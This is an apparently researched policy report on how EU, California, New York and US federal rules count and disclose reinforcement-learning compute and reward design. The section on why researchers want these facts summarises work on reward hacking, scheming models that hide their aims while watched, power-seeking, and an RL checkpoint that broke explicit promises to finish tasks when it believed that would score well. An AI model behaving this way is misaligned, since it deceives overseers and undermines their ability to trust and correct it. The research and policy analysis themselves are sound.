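# Legal reporting requirements covering AI training compute and training methods

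## What there is to report about how a model is trained

Several governments have passed or drafted laws that require developers of large AI models to disclose something about how they built them. The European Union did so in its AI Act, California in SB 53, and New York in the RAISE Act. United States federal agencies also drafted rules in 2023 and 2024. Some disclosures go to the public and some only to officials. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that went into making a model. All of these regimes use it to help decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

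Training compute is a single total, though, and developers now divide it among quite different kinds of training. Some safety researchers most want to know how much reinforcement learning a model received and what that training rewarded.

### From pre-training to a step of reinforcement learning

The developer first pre-trains the model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Each prediction error leads to a small correction in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The pre-trained model can continue almost any document but is not yet a good assistant. All later training is called post-training. Some of it is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead makes its own attempts, a scoring process marks them, and the training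 software adjusts the model towards those that scored well.

In a coding task, for example, the prompt gives the model a software project with a bug and a request to fix it. The model generates, say, sixteen attempts, or rollouts. In each one it may open files, edit them, run the program, read the error message and try again, so a single rollout can be many thousands of tokens long. When a rollout ends, a script runs a set of tests and gives a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. If four of the sixteen rollouts pass, the average score is 0.25, and the update makes the tokens in the four successes somewhat more likely and the tokens in the twelve failures somewhat less likely. The next step uses new prompts and the slightly changed model.

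This procedure does not identify which edit fixed the bug. Every action in a passing rollout gets credit, including pointless ones. If the tests are weak, even an edit that passes them without fixing anything gets credit. Researchers call this reward hacking.

An RL step uses compute both to generate the rollouts and to learn from them. According to *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), generating a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and one training pass over it takes 6N. An RL token therefore takes about 8N operations, compared with 6N for a token of pre-training text.

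### What the score looks at, and what does the scoring

The test script gives an outcome-based reward, which depends only on the end result. A developer could instead score the intermediate steps, for instance by marking each line of a proof as sound or unsound. Opinion on which works better has changed over time. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) described a "critical shift" towards scoring the steps. Nine months later, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) listed among the field's lessons that outcome-only rewards are enough for maths and code.

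Training with outcome-based rewards is harder on long tasks. If a model gets each step right nine times in ten and a task needs fifty right steps in a row, only about one rollout in two hundred succeeds, and a batch of sixteen will usually contain no success to learn from. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified version of this situation, that the batch size needed for steady progress grows exponentially with the length of the task. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this problem about as well as scoring every step would. Outcome-only training on long tasks can also work in practice. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model, trained this way on only 90 tasks, reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a test bed of everyday chores in simulated apps. The same approach improved software repair.

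Developers also choose how to score a model's outputs. They can score code with tests and maths with answer keys, but no script can mark a research report. For such work, they can train a second model, called a learned reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They can also write a rubric of grading criteria and have a language model judge each rollout against it. *RubricEM* (2026) describes agents that learned to do research by the rubric method, with rubrics that changed during training.

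A reward model or a judge can assess the final answer, the steps or the model's written reasoning, so a developer who discloses only that it "used a reward model" has not disclosed which of these the reward model assessed. Many runs also mix methods. The standard example in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model.

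### How much, what fraction, and how long

RL scale means how much reinforcement learning a model received, and it has no single unit. If a model with 100 billion parameters trains for 1,000 steps, each with 64 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout, its developer could truthfully report 1,000 steps, about a million rollouts, about ten billion tokens, or roughly 8 × 10^21 operations (at 8N per token, where N is the number of parameters). The runs in *RubricEM* took 600 steps and about eight days on 16 H100 chips, but readers can't compare that with a figure in rollouts unless they know how many rollouts each step used.

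RL share is the fraction of total training compute used for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best RL share for small models rises from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Commercial models are far larger, so the upward trend is probably more informative than the percentages. For a complete training pipeline, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts RL at about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of the total excluding data generated offline beforehand.

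Generating rollouts took up most of the RL hours for that pipeline's reasoning models, but on the 8N estimate it accounts for only a quarter of the operations. RL's share of the same run can evidently differ a good deal between chip-hours and FLOP, so a filing that gives a percentage would need to state which unit it uses.

Early legal debate assumed that none of this mattered much. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, calls post-training "far less compute-intensive than pre-training", which is no longer true in general. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, relied on the belief that bigger pre-training runs drive progress, while companies were turning to other methods.

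Task length is the amount of work between the prompt and the score. It can be measured in tokens, actions, elapsed time or the time a skilled person would need. It describes the training tasks and may differ from the length of task the finished model can handle, since a model trained on one-hour tasks may be able to complete day-long ones.

### Why some researchers want these facts

Some researchers argue that heavy outcome-based RL on long tasks makes a model more likely to scheme. A scheming model hides its own aims and behaves as its developers intend while it believes they are training or testing it, and pursues those aims when it believes nobody is watching.

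They argue that pre-training rewards a good prediction and gives the model nothing for changing what happens next, while RL rewards an action for what it contributes to the final score, so with enough RL the model comes to choose actions for their consequences. Alec Harris (2026), in *power seeking agents will likely be developed*, names three things that push a model this way, which are RL's share of compute, the length of RL tasks, and how much general problem-solving the tasks demand. An agent that cares about consequences then has a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, suggested that longer tasks would also give a model more practice at thinking about distant effects, and so make it at least somewhat more likely to form aims that outlast the task. Training may not remove such aims because, as Mallen and Shlegeris point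 out, top scores can go to an agent that simply wants reward, to one that wants long-run power and plays along in order to be deployed, or to one with a mix of narrower drives.

The main doubt concerns the length of training tasks. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, speaking in a personal capacity, that developers will not run RL on year-long tasks but perhaps on tasks lasting "a week or a month at most". Such training would most naturally produce a model that takes every chance to raise its score within that time. Shah thinks this is very different from an ambition to take over the world, which needs a much longer horizon, and that a leap from one to the other is possible but not the default. Carlsmith concedes that training cannot directly punish a model for ignoring what happens after the task ends, and that it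 does penalise a model for giving up score now to gain something later. Fabien Roger (2025), in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, adds that RL mostly teaches task-specific tricks and leaves the model close to the human-like habits it picked up in pre-training. Roger still put the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, down from perhaps 25% in 2022.

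A commenter on Roger's post replied that models lack hidden long-term goals only because developers do not yet often train them over long horizons. If that is right, both sides' expectations depend on the length of RL tasks, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

The experiments so far are about as consistent with the doubt as with the argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on invented documents, so that one copy believed the grader (the automated process that scores outputs) rewarded finishing the task and another believed it rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise to finish the task 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures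 were 40% and 24%. More RL therefore made the model more responsive to whatever it thought would score well. This is reward-seeking, which is roughly what Shah would predict, and it need not involve any long-term aim.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that RL could amplify scheming without rewarding it. This happened in a model they had first given certain traits, but largely not in a control model without them. An outsider therefore could not tell from the scale of RL alone whether a model schemes. Knowing the scale would still help outsiders decide which models deserve a closer look, and would help more if they also knew the task lengths and the reward design.

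### Four kinds of duty, and four questions for each rule

A law can require a developer to publish a fact about training. California and New York, for example, require developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. A law can also require the developer to file the fact with an authority. California, for example, requires large developers to submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. A weaker duty is to hand over the fact only if an authority requests it. The weakest duty is to keep a record of the fact, which an inspector or a court might find later.

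These duties have different weaknesses. Developers have good reason to keep published figures vague, because rivals can read them too. A figure filed with an agency can be exact, but the agency may never release it. If a developer only has to disclose information on request, an official has to know what to request, and may not think to ask for the average length of an RL task. If a company only has to keep records, nobody outside it may see them until the model is obsolete.

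Four questions settle what any particular rule would reveal about RL:

- **Does the rule cover this developer?** The answer often turns on training compute, and in some laws on revenue too. Crossing a compute threshold does not necessarily mean reporting the figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends thresholds as a filter, a way of picking out models for further scrutiny.
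- **Does the rule require the item itself?** A developer can report its total training compute to the last digit without disclosing the RL share, and can describe its safety tests at length without a word on what the training rewarded.
- **In what detail?** "We used reinforcement learning on coding tasks" is a description of a training method. So is a table of rollouts, task lengths and scoring methods.
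- **Who sees it, and when?** A report due at deployment comes after the training is over, and possibly after months in which the developer has already been using the model internally.

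## Counting training compute when reinforcement learning is included

To find out which duties apply to a new model, a compliance officer must first add up its training compute. In the EU, a model normally counts as general-purpose, which brings basic documentation duties, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission and meet stricter requirements. California, New York and the 2023 federal executive order all set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

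Only the EU has published detailed instructions for adding up training compute, in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission also committed to reviewing them as technology and markets change, but it does not appear to have published a revised annex so far.

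### Two definitions and two formulas

The annex defines training compute in two ways. A provider assessing whether a model poses systemic risk estimates its cumulative training compute, and the general rule is to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". For a model without systemic risk, training compute includes only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. On a plain reading, the broader definition applies to the 10^25 threshold and the narrower one to the 10^23 threshold.

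Providers may use any method of estimation, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based formula is

C = N·L·H·U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider works out each period separately and adds the results. In one of the Commission's own examples, a developer used 200,000 hours of chip time at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

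The architecture-based formula is

C ≈ 6·P·D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four to work out the correction. Repeated text counts each time, so a model that reads the same 61 billion tokens 164 times has trained on about 10 trillion. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, and its provider needs the more general version, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

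Whichever method the provider picks, it must document its assumptions and give an estimate that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), would have allowed only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%.

### Where the parts of an RL run fall

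The annex doesn't use the term "reinforcement learning" (RL). In the draft, the AI Office listed reinforcement learning from human feedback among the activities that count toward training compute. The Commission decided that methods change too fast for a complete list, so the final version gives a general rule with examples of what counts and what doesn't. The officer has to match each part of an RL run to the most similar example.

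| Compute spent on | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Parameter updates in pre-training, fine-tuning and RL | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating RL rollouts | Almost certainly, as private synthetic data |
| Running a reward model or judge on the rollouts | Unclear, but the general rule points to yes |
| Training a reward model or value function | Need not count |
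| Training the parent model in distillation | Need not count |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not count |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Need not count |

Generating rollouts is technically inference, since the model is simply producing text, but its purpose is training. The classification matters because every existing regime compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches duties to training compute and none attaches any to inference. For the 10^25 test, the Commission's rule on synthetic data probably means that rollouts count. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission expects it to count the compute for all 100, and an RL batch works in much the same way. In *Thomson*, a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and tax work, Chen, Parker and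 colleagues (2026) point out that a prompt's group of rollouts contributes nothing to the update when they all get the same score. The developer still used compute to generate that group, and on the broad definition this compute still seems to count.

Under the narrow definition, it is much less clear whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts. It is hard to say that compute "directly" contributed to an update if it changed no parameter, and even a successful rollout only provides data for an update. An officer checking a small model against the 10^23 threshold could reasonably count the compute used for updates and leave out the compute used for generation.

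The status of reward models is harder to settle, because the exemption covers training them but the annex does not address running them. The exemption for evaluations applies only to purely diagnostic work that does not improve the model, so it does not cover scoring rollouts when the scores steer the next update, though a provider might argue that scoring is a kind of evaluation. The same reasoning applies to the frozen copy of the model that some RL methods run over each rollout to stop the trained model from drifting too far. The compute involved is not always small, because a developer can use a judge several times larger than the model it is training.

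The Commission's rules conflict over value functions. A value function predicts how well a rollout will score, and some methods train one alongside the model. The compute used to train it is exempt, whether or not the value function "coincides with the concerned model". But if the two share most of their parameters, the same operations also update the main model, and the Commission wants direct updates counted in every case. The second rule is more emphatic, so a cautious officer would count those operations.

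The AI Act's recital 111 describes cumulative compute as covering activities "prior to deployment", yet the Commission tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring throughout the model's life in case its compute crosses the threshold later. This difference could matter because developers often keep training a model after release. The draft would have treated a developer's own later training as producing a distinct model once it used more than a third of the threshold compute. The final text dropped this rule, and further training by the original provider now never creates a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. Compute used for RL in successive updates would therefore count toward a single total.

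### A worked example

For a dense model with 10^11 parameters, pre-trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% under the systemic-risk threshold.

The developer then runs RL in which the model generates 2 × 10^12 tokens. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP at 2P operations per token, and training on them takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 6P per token. RL therefore adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. RL accounts for about 15% of that total.

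In this example, the total exceeds 10^25 whether or not the doubtful items are counted. It would be 1.02 × 10^25 without generation, and about 1.10 × 10^25 with generation and a judge as large as the model that read every rollout once. If the developer had stopped at 1.6 × 10^12 generated tokens, however, the total would be 9.96 × 10^24 counting only the updates and 1.03 × 10^25 counting generation as well. The model's legal class would then depend on how the officer interpreted the rule on synthetic data.

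An officer who forgot to count the RL stage would report 9.0 × 10^24. The true figure is only 18% higher, which is within the 30% margin. The omission would still be a mistake under the guidelines, because the margin is for uncertainty about quantities and does not permit a provider to leave out updates it knows about. But an official who saw only the total could not detect it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that existing compute rules rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that no regime has an independent technical way to verify them.

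The 6·P·D shortcut also fits RL less well than it fits pre-training. It leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens, and this compute grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats the formula as safe if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, a condition that every large model easily meets. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that it cites instead compares the context with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters. A model with 10^11 parameters might have layers about 10,000 numbers wide. With standard attention, a rollout of 100,000 tokens would then take roughly 80% more compute per token than the formula gives. If all the RL in the example consisted of rollouts that long, it would add nearly 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

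Agents make even the number of tokens ambiguous. In the long research tasks that Chen and colleagues used for RL, the software sent the whole conversation, including retrieved documents, back to the model at every turn. Unless the system stores its earlier calculations, the model may process the same token many times, even if it generated that token only once or the token came from a retrieved document. The annex has no instructions for counting tokens in this case.

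### A count from practice

The hardware formula does not require counting tokens, but its result depends heavily on U. Unusually, Chen and colleagues published a full stage-by-stage calculation using the annex's method, which makes the difficulty easy to see.

The developer started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, and continued its pre-training before two stages of preference tuning and two of RL. Continued pre-training took 2.50 × 10^23 of the programme's 4.60 × 10^23 FLOP, and the two RL stages together took about 2.0 × 10^23, or 44%. In each RL stage, the developer set aside 32 chips to run the language models that judged the rollouts, and counted those chips as a separate block. They accounted for about 6% of the total compute. So at least one developer has read the annex as requiring the compute used to run judges to be counted.

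Continued pre-training used 85% of the chips' peak speed. The first RL stage used about 35%, because its short, varied tasks and the wait for scores left chips idle, and the second used about 56%. These percentages were measured on a smaller model, and the RL measurements varied widely, with a spread of 16.5 points around the first figure and 19.3 around the second. The uncertainty in each RL stage is therefore more than 30% of that stage's estimate. The total is less uncertain, and would change by about a sixth even if both RL figures were off in the same direction. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout, which the team describes as conservative, would have caused a larger error, cutting the reported compute by more than half.

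Their total excludes the compute used to make Qwen3.5-397B. Whether it should include that compute depends on which test applies. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Only the compute used for the modification counts toward that threshold. If the company can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

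For the 10^25 test, however, the Commission wants providers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build on, for example when they start a model from those weights. Chen and colleagues compared only their own 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP with 10^25 and concluded that the stricter tier did not apply. Their conclusion is probably still right. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion parameters per token, so each trillion tokens of its pre-training took roughly 10^23 FLOP, and it would have had to be trained on more than 90 trillion tokens for the combined total to exceed 10^25. A company that started from a larger model could not safely leave out the earlier compute.

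Under the guidelines' one-third rule, outside developers can do a lot of RL on a model before they count as its provider. In the worked example, an outside developer could run RL on more than 4 trillion generated tokens, over twice as many as the original developer used, before reaching that point.

### What distillation leaves out

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the output of a parent model. The Commission exempts the compute used to train the parent, but counts the compute used to generate the student's training data if that data is private.

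Suppose the parent is the model from the worked example, with its 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP of RL. The student has 10^10 parameters and is pre-trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The parent generates 10^11 tokens of solutions to hard problems, using 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer trains the student on the best quarter of them, which adds 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The student's total is about 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. None of that compute is RL, although the student has learned to imitate behaviour that RL produced in the parent. If the developer publishes the solutions, it need not count the compute used to generate them either.

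This may be a defensible way to measure the student's capabilities, since a small model will usually be weaker than its parent, but it is a poor guide to what training shaped the student's behavior.

The exemption could also remove RL from the count of a full-sized model. Suppose the developer in the worked example runs its RL on a copy of the pre-trained model, collects the copy's best solutions, and fine-tunes the original on them. Generating 10^11 tokens of solutions and training on a quarter of them adds less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the final model's total is about 9.04 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. The RL compute is left out because it was used to train a parent model, and the exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". But the RL plainly contributed to the final model's capabilities, which is the Commission's general test. A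 provider who relied on the exemption here would be following the wording of the example but going against the rule it is meant to illustrate, and it is unclear how the AI Office would respond.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) states that a distilled model's compute includes the compute used to train the original model as well as that used for distillation. This reading is hard to reconcile with the exemption, but it has some support in another passage, where the Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A slimmed-down version of a systemic-risk model might therefore inherit that status without any new calculation. A student model with its own pre-training run, like the one above, would not obviously inherit it.

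Training compute is hardest to calculate for providers who distil from another company's model through a paid service. They must count the forward passes that produced their data, but they do not know the size of that model or how many of its outputs were discarded. The AI Office acknowledged this problem in its draft and proposed to accept reasonable estimates if providers documented them.

### What counts towards 10^26

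The American texts are shorter than the Commission's annex. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It is clearer than the annex in that it names reinforcement learning, but it is vaguer in most other respects, with no formula, error margin or list of exemptions.

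Suppose a model with 3 × 10^11 parameters is pre-trained on 5 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^25 operations. RL on 5 × 10^12 generated tokens adds 9 × 10^24 operations for updates and 3 × 10^24 for generation. The model is a frontier model if both are counted, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26, but not if only the updates are, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25. Computing "for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating the rollouts, since there is nothing to learn from without them. On the same reading, it would include running the reward model, and perhaps training it, which the EU exempts.

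SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU counts only floating-point ones. Developers can save money by generating rollouts in low-precision integer arithmetic. Read literally, only SB 53 would count these operations. The Commission tells providers to treat all operations equally regardless of precision, but it is referring to floating-point precision.

California's law does not mention distillation, but the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The second part would have closed most of the gap described above, since a distilled model would have qualified because of its parent, regardless of its own compute total. The first part had no clause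 on fine-tuning or RL. The governor signed the act in December 2025 with an agreement on amendments that would bring it close to SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, set its threshold at $100 million of training cost. A test based on cost would capture RL without any debate about which operations count, as long as the law specified which expenses to include.

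Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It did not define what training included, so a developer could have counted the whole process or only the original run. The model with 1.02 × 10^26 operations would have been covered only if the whole process counted.

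### Whether post-training should count at all

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight, because it tracks capabilities and risks, developers can quantify it, regulators can get the figure early, and outsiders can verify it.

Those reasons support counting pre-training alone. A pre-training run is one large project that a company plans months ahead, and its size is more or less fixed when the company reserves the chips. Post-training happens later and in pieces, some of them after release, and developers add more whenever it seems to help. Counting it means that a model can cross a threshold late and unexpectedly, and raises awkward questions about the many small firms that fine-tune other people's models. In 2024, leaving it out also seemed to make little difference to the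 total. As late as April 2025, the AI Office wrote in its draft that pre-training was still the "vast majority" of the total. It proposed that developers notify the Commission based on their pre-training estimate, and that later stages be monitored in case they pushed a model over the threshold.

The counterargument is that a rule of this kind would let developers keep compute out of the official count by using it for RL. The developer in the worked example could hold pre-training at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and use the same amount for RL, which would be enough to generate about 11 trillion tokens. Training would have used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the official figure would be half that. Caputo's warning about rules tied to pre-training applies most strongly here.

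Developers can also forecast RL compute, which weakens the argument from early measurement. The final guidelines ask them to estimate the cumulative total, including RL, before the large pre-training run begins. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre to which Heim contributed, likewise proposed that notification be due when a company commits resources to pre-training. It also called for more clarity about how certain a company has to be that it will exceed the threshold. A forecast of RL compute will be less accurate than one of pre-training compute, but a 30% margin allows for a good deal of error.

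A better objection to the combined total is that a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pre-training may improve a model's capabilities by very different amounts, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. One way to address this is to limit post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international AI agreements, includes one by Scher that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP in total and post-training above 10^23. Under such a rule, a developer would have to state the two figures separately, so post-training compute would no longer be hidden in a much larger total.

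Counting all training compute also puts more models over the 10^25 threshold that EU legislators set in 2023. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to spare their own companies, and that the Commission could raise it alone through a delegated act. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to doing so, although dozens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Raising the threshold would be a more honest remedy than narrowing what counts, because it would let smaller models out of the stricter class and keep the total complete for the largest ones.

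## What the EU AI Act makes developers document

The EU AI Act determines who must receive a model's training compute figure and what must accompany it. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file on it, give a shorter set of documents to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Authorities get the technical file only "upon request". Article 52 also requires providers to notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk.

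Providers that release a model openly, with its parameters and information on its architecture and use, don't have to keep the file or prepare the documents for other companies unless the model poses systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

These duties have applied since August 2025. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. It amends the AI Act mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems. It changes Articles 50 and 56 but not Articles 51 to 55. Its recitals explain changes to several other annexes but do not mention Annex XI, which lists the contents of the technical file. The law firm Steptoe's summary,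 *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, confirms that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models.

### What Annex XI covers

Section 1 of Annex XI applies to all general-purpose models, and Section 2 adds items for systemic-risk models. Section 1, as reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XI Technical documentation referred to in Article 53(1), point (a)*, requires a provider to describe the design of the training process, including "training methodologies and techniques", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The provider must also record "the computational resources used to train the model", such as the number of floating-point operations, the training time, and "other relevant details related to the training". Other required items include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training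 data and energy consumption.

RL is plainly a training technique, so a provider that used a lot of it could not describe its training process without mentioning it. But the annex does not require providers to divide compute by stage. RL's share is covered only if it counts among the "other relevant details", and the provider initially decides whether it does.

The phrase about what the model is "designed to optimise for" is the part of Section 1 closest to a question about reward. RL optimises a model for its score, so on a strict reading the provider should explain what earned a high score, such as passing a set of tests or satisfying a judge. But the phrase refers to the model's design, not the training signal, so a provider could also honestly answer that it designed the model to give helpful, accurate and safe answers. That answer would not show, as the strict one would, whether the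 score depended on the result, the steps or the written reasoning.

The duty is more flexible because providers must answer this item "as applicable", and all of Section 1 applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". For the largest models, the second qualification should, if anything, call for more detail.

### The Model Documentation Form, field by field

Providers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, turns the annex into a form with boxes and suggested word limits. Companies that sign the chapter commit to documenting everything on the form, but may use their own layout. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply, at least until an official European standard exists.

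Even if a signatory completes every field, its adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance under the chapter's own terms. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act, so the Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

The table below shows what an honest but minimal answer to each relevant field would reveal about a model trained with a lot of RL.

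| Field | Does it mention RL? | Does it give the amount? | Does it describe the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the training process | Yes, probably in one sentence | No | Perhaps as a general aim |
| Decision rationale | Only if the provider considers RL a key choice | No | No |
| Total training compute | No | Only as part of the total | No |
| Method of measuring compute | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | No |
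| Training time | No | Only as part of the total | No |
| Total parameters | No | No | No |
| Number of data points | No | Unclear | No |
| How data was obtained and selected | Perhaps, as synthetic data | No | Perhaps who or what rated the data |

**Design of the training process.** The provider describes the main stages of training in general terms, including the techniques used and what the model is designed to optimise for. The recommended length is 400 words, but the sample answer in the *Model Documentation Form* has fewer than 80. One sentence of the sample names the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and another describes pre-training on next-word prediction. The last sentence covers all of post-training, which consists of ten epochs (passes through the data) on a dataset of human preferences, meant to align the model with human values and make it more useful.

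That sentence does not even make clear whether the developer used RL. A developer can train a reward model on human preferences and run RL against it, or adjust the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers without RL. Ten passes through a fixed dataset sounds more like the direct method, since RL normally generates new rollouts during training. The sentence also gives the purpose of the training without describing a score. It roughly describes how developers turned language models into assistants in about 2022, before they trained them heavily on coding and maths problems.

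A provider could update the sample by adding that the model then underwent reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and computer-use tasks to improve its reasoning. This addition would be true and probably enough for a "general description", but it would leave out the number of rollouts, the length of the tasks and the scoring method.

The word limit leaves enough room for a provider to write: "RL took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and 40 million rollouts averaging 50,000 tokens. Test scripts scored the result in 70% of rollouts, and a language model judged the final answer in the rest. No score depended on the written reasoning." These roughly forty words would tell safety researchers most of what they want to know, but nothing on the form prompts a provider to include them.

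Under **Decision rationale**, the provider explains how and why it made the key design choices in training, in a recommended 200 words. Putting a large part of the budget into RL, or scoring only outcomes, is surely a key choice. But the provider chooses which decisions to discuss, so it could leave these out and write only about the data mix and model size.

The officer enters **total training compute** as a single number with at least two significant figures. The model in the previous section's worked example would appear as 1.1 × 10^25. This total includes the compute used for RL, but a reader can't tell from it how much that was. The second digit also suggests more precision than the estimate may have, since the Commission's guidelines on counting compute allow an error of 30%.

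**Method of measuring compute.** The provider then explains how it measured or estimated the total, in a field with no recommended length. Whether the file shows RL's share of training compute may depend on the method used. A provider that adds up compute stage by stage, as the Thomson Reuters team did, would naturally list RL separately, while one that applies the hardware formula to the whole project at once would have no reason to mention it.

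The provider fills in this field only "in the absence of a delegated act", a binding Commission measure that sets a standard method. Such a measure would make the totals easier to compare, but unless it required figures for each stage, it could also remove the field where RL compute is most likely to appear.

**Training time.** The provider gives the duration in calendar days and in hardware days, such as 4 × 10^5 Nvidia A100 days, and describes the period measured, for example "from the start of pre-training to the end of post-training". One significant figure is enough, so 4 × 10^5 could mean anything from 350,000 to 450,000 chip-days. The reported figure could therefore be the same with or without an RL stage that took a tenth of the chip time.

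The **total parameters** field gives no information about training. It is also of limited use for checking the compute figure, because it includes parameters that a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use for any given token. Using Qwen3.5-397B's total in the standard formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

**Number of data points.** The provider defines a unit, such as tokens or documents, and gives the size of the training data to at least two significant figures. It is unclear from the form whether RL rollouts count as training data. The officer in the worked example could enter 1.5 × 10^13 tokens for pre-training alone or 1.7 × 10^13 with the rollouts included. Counting only the RL tasks, and not the attempts at them, would not change either figure because there are far too few tasks.

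**How data was obtained and selected.** The provider describes, in a recommended 300 words, how it annotated data and which models and methods it used to generate synthetic data. A provider that treats rollouts as private synthetic data when it counts compute should describe them here too, for consistency. It might also mention that people or a language model rated the outputs. It is less clear whether to include a test script that marks a rollout as a pass or a fail, because the script neither generates data nor annotates it in the usual sense.

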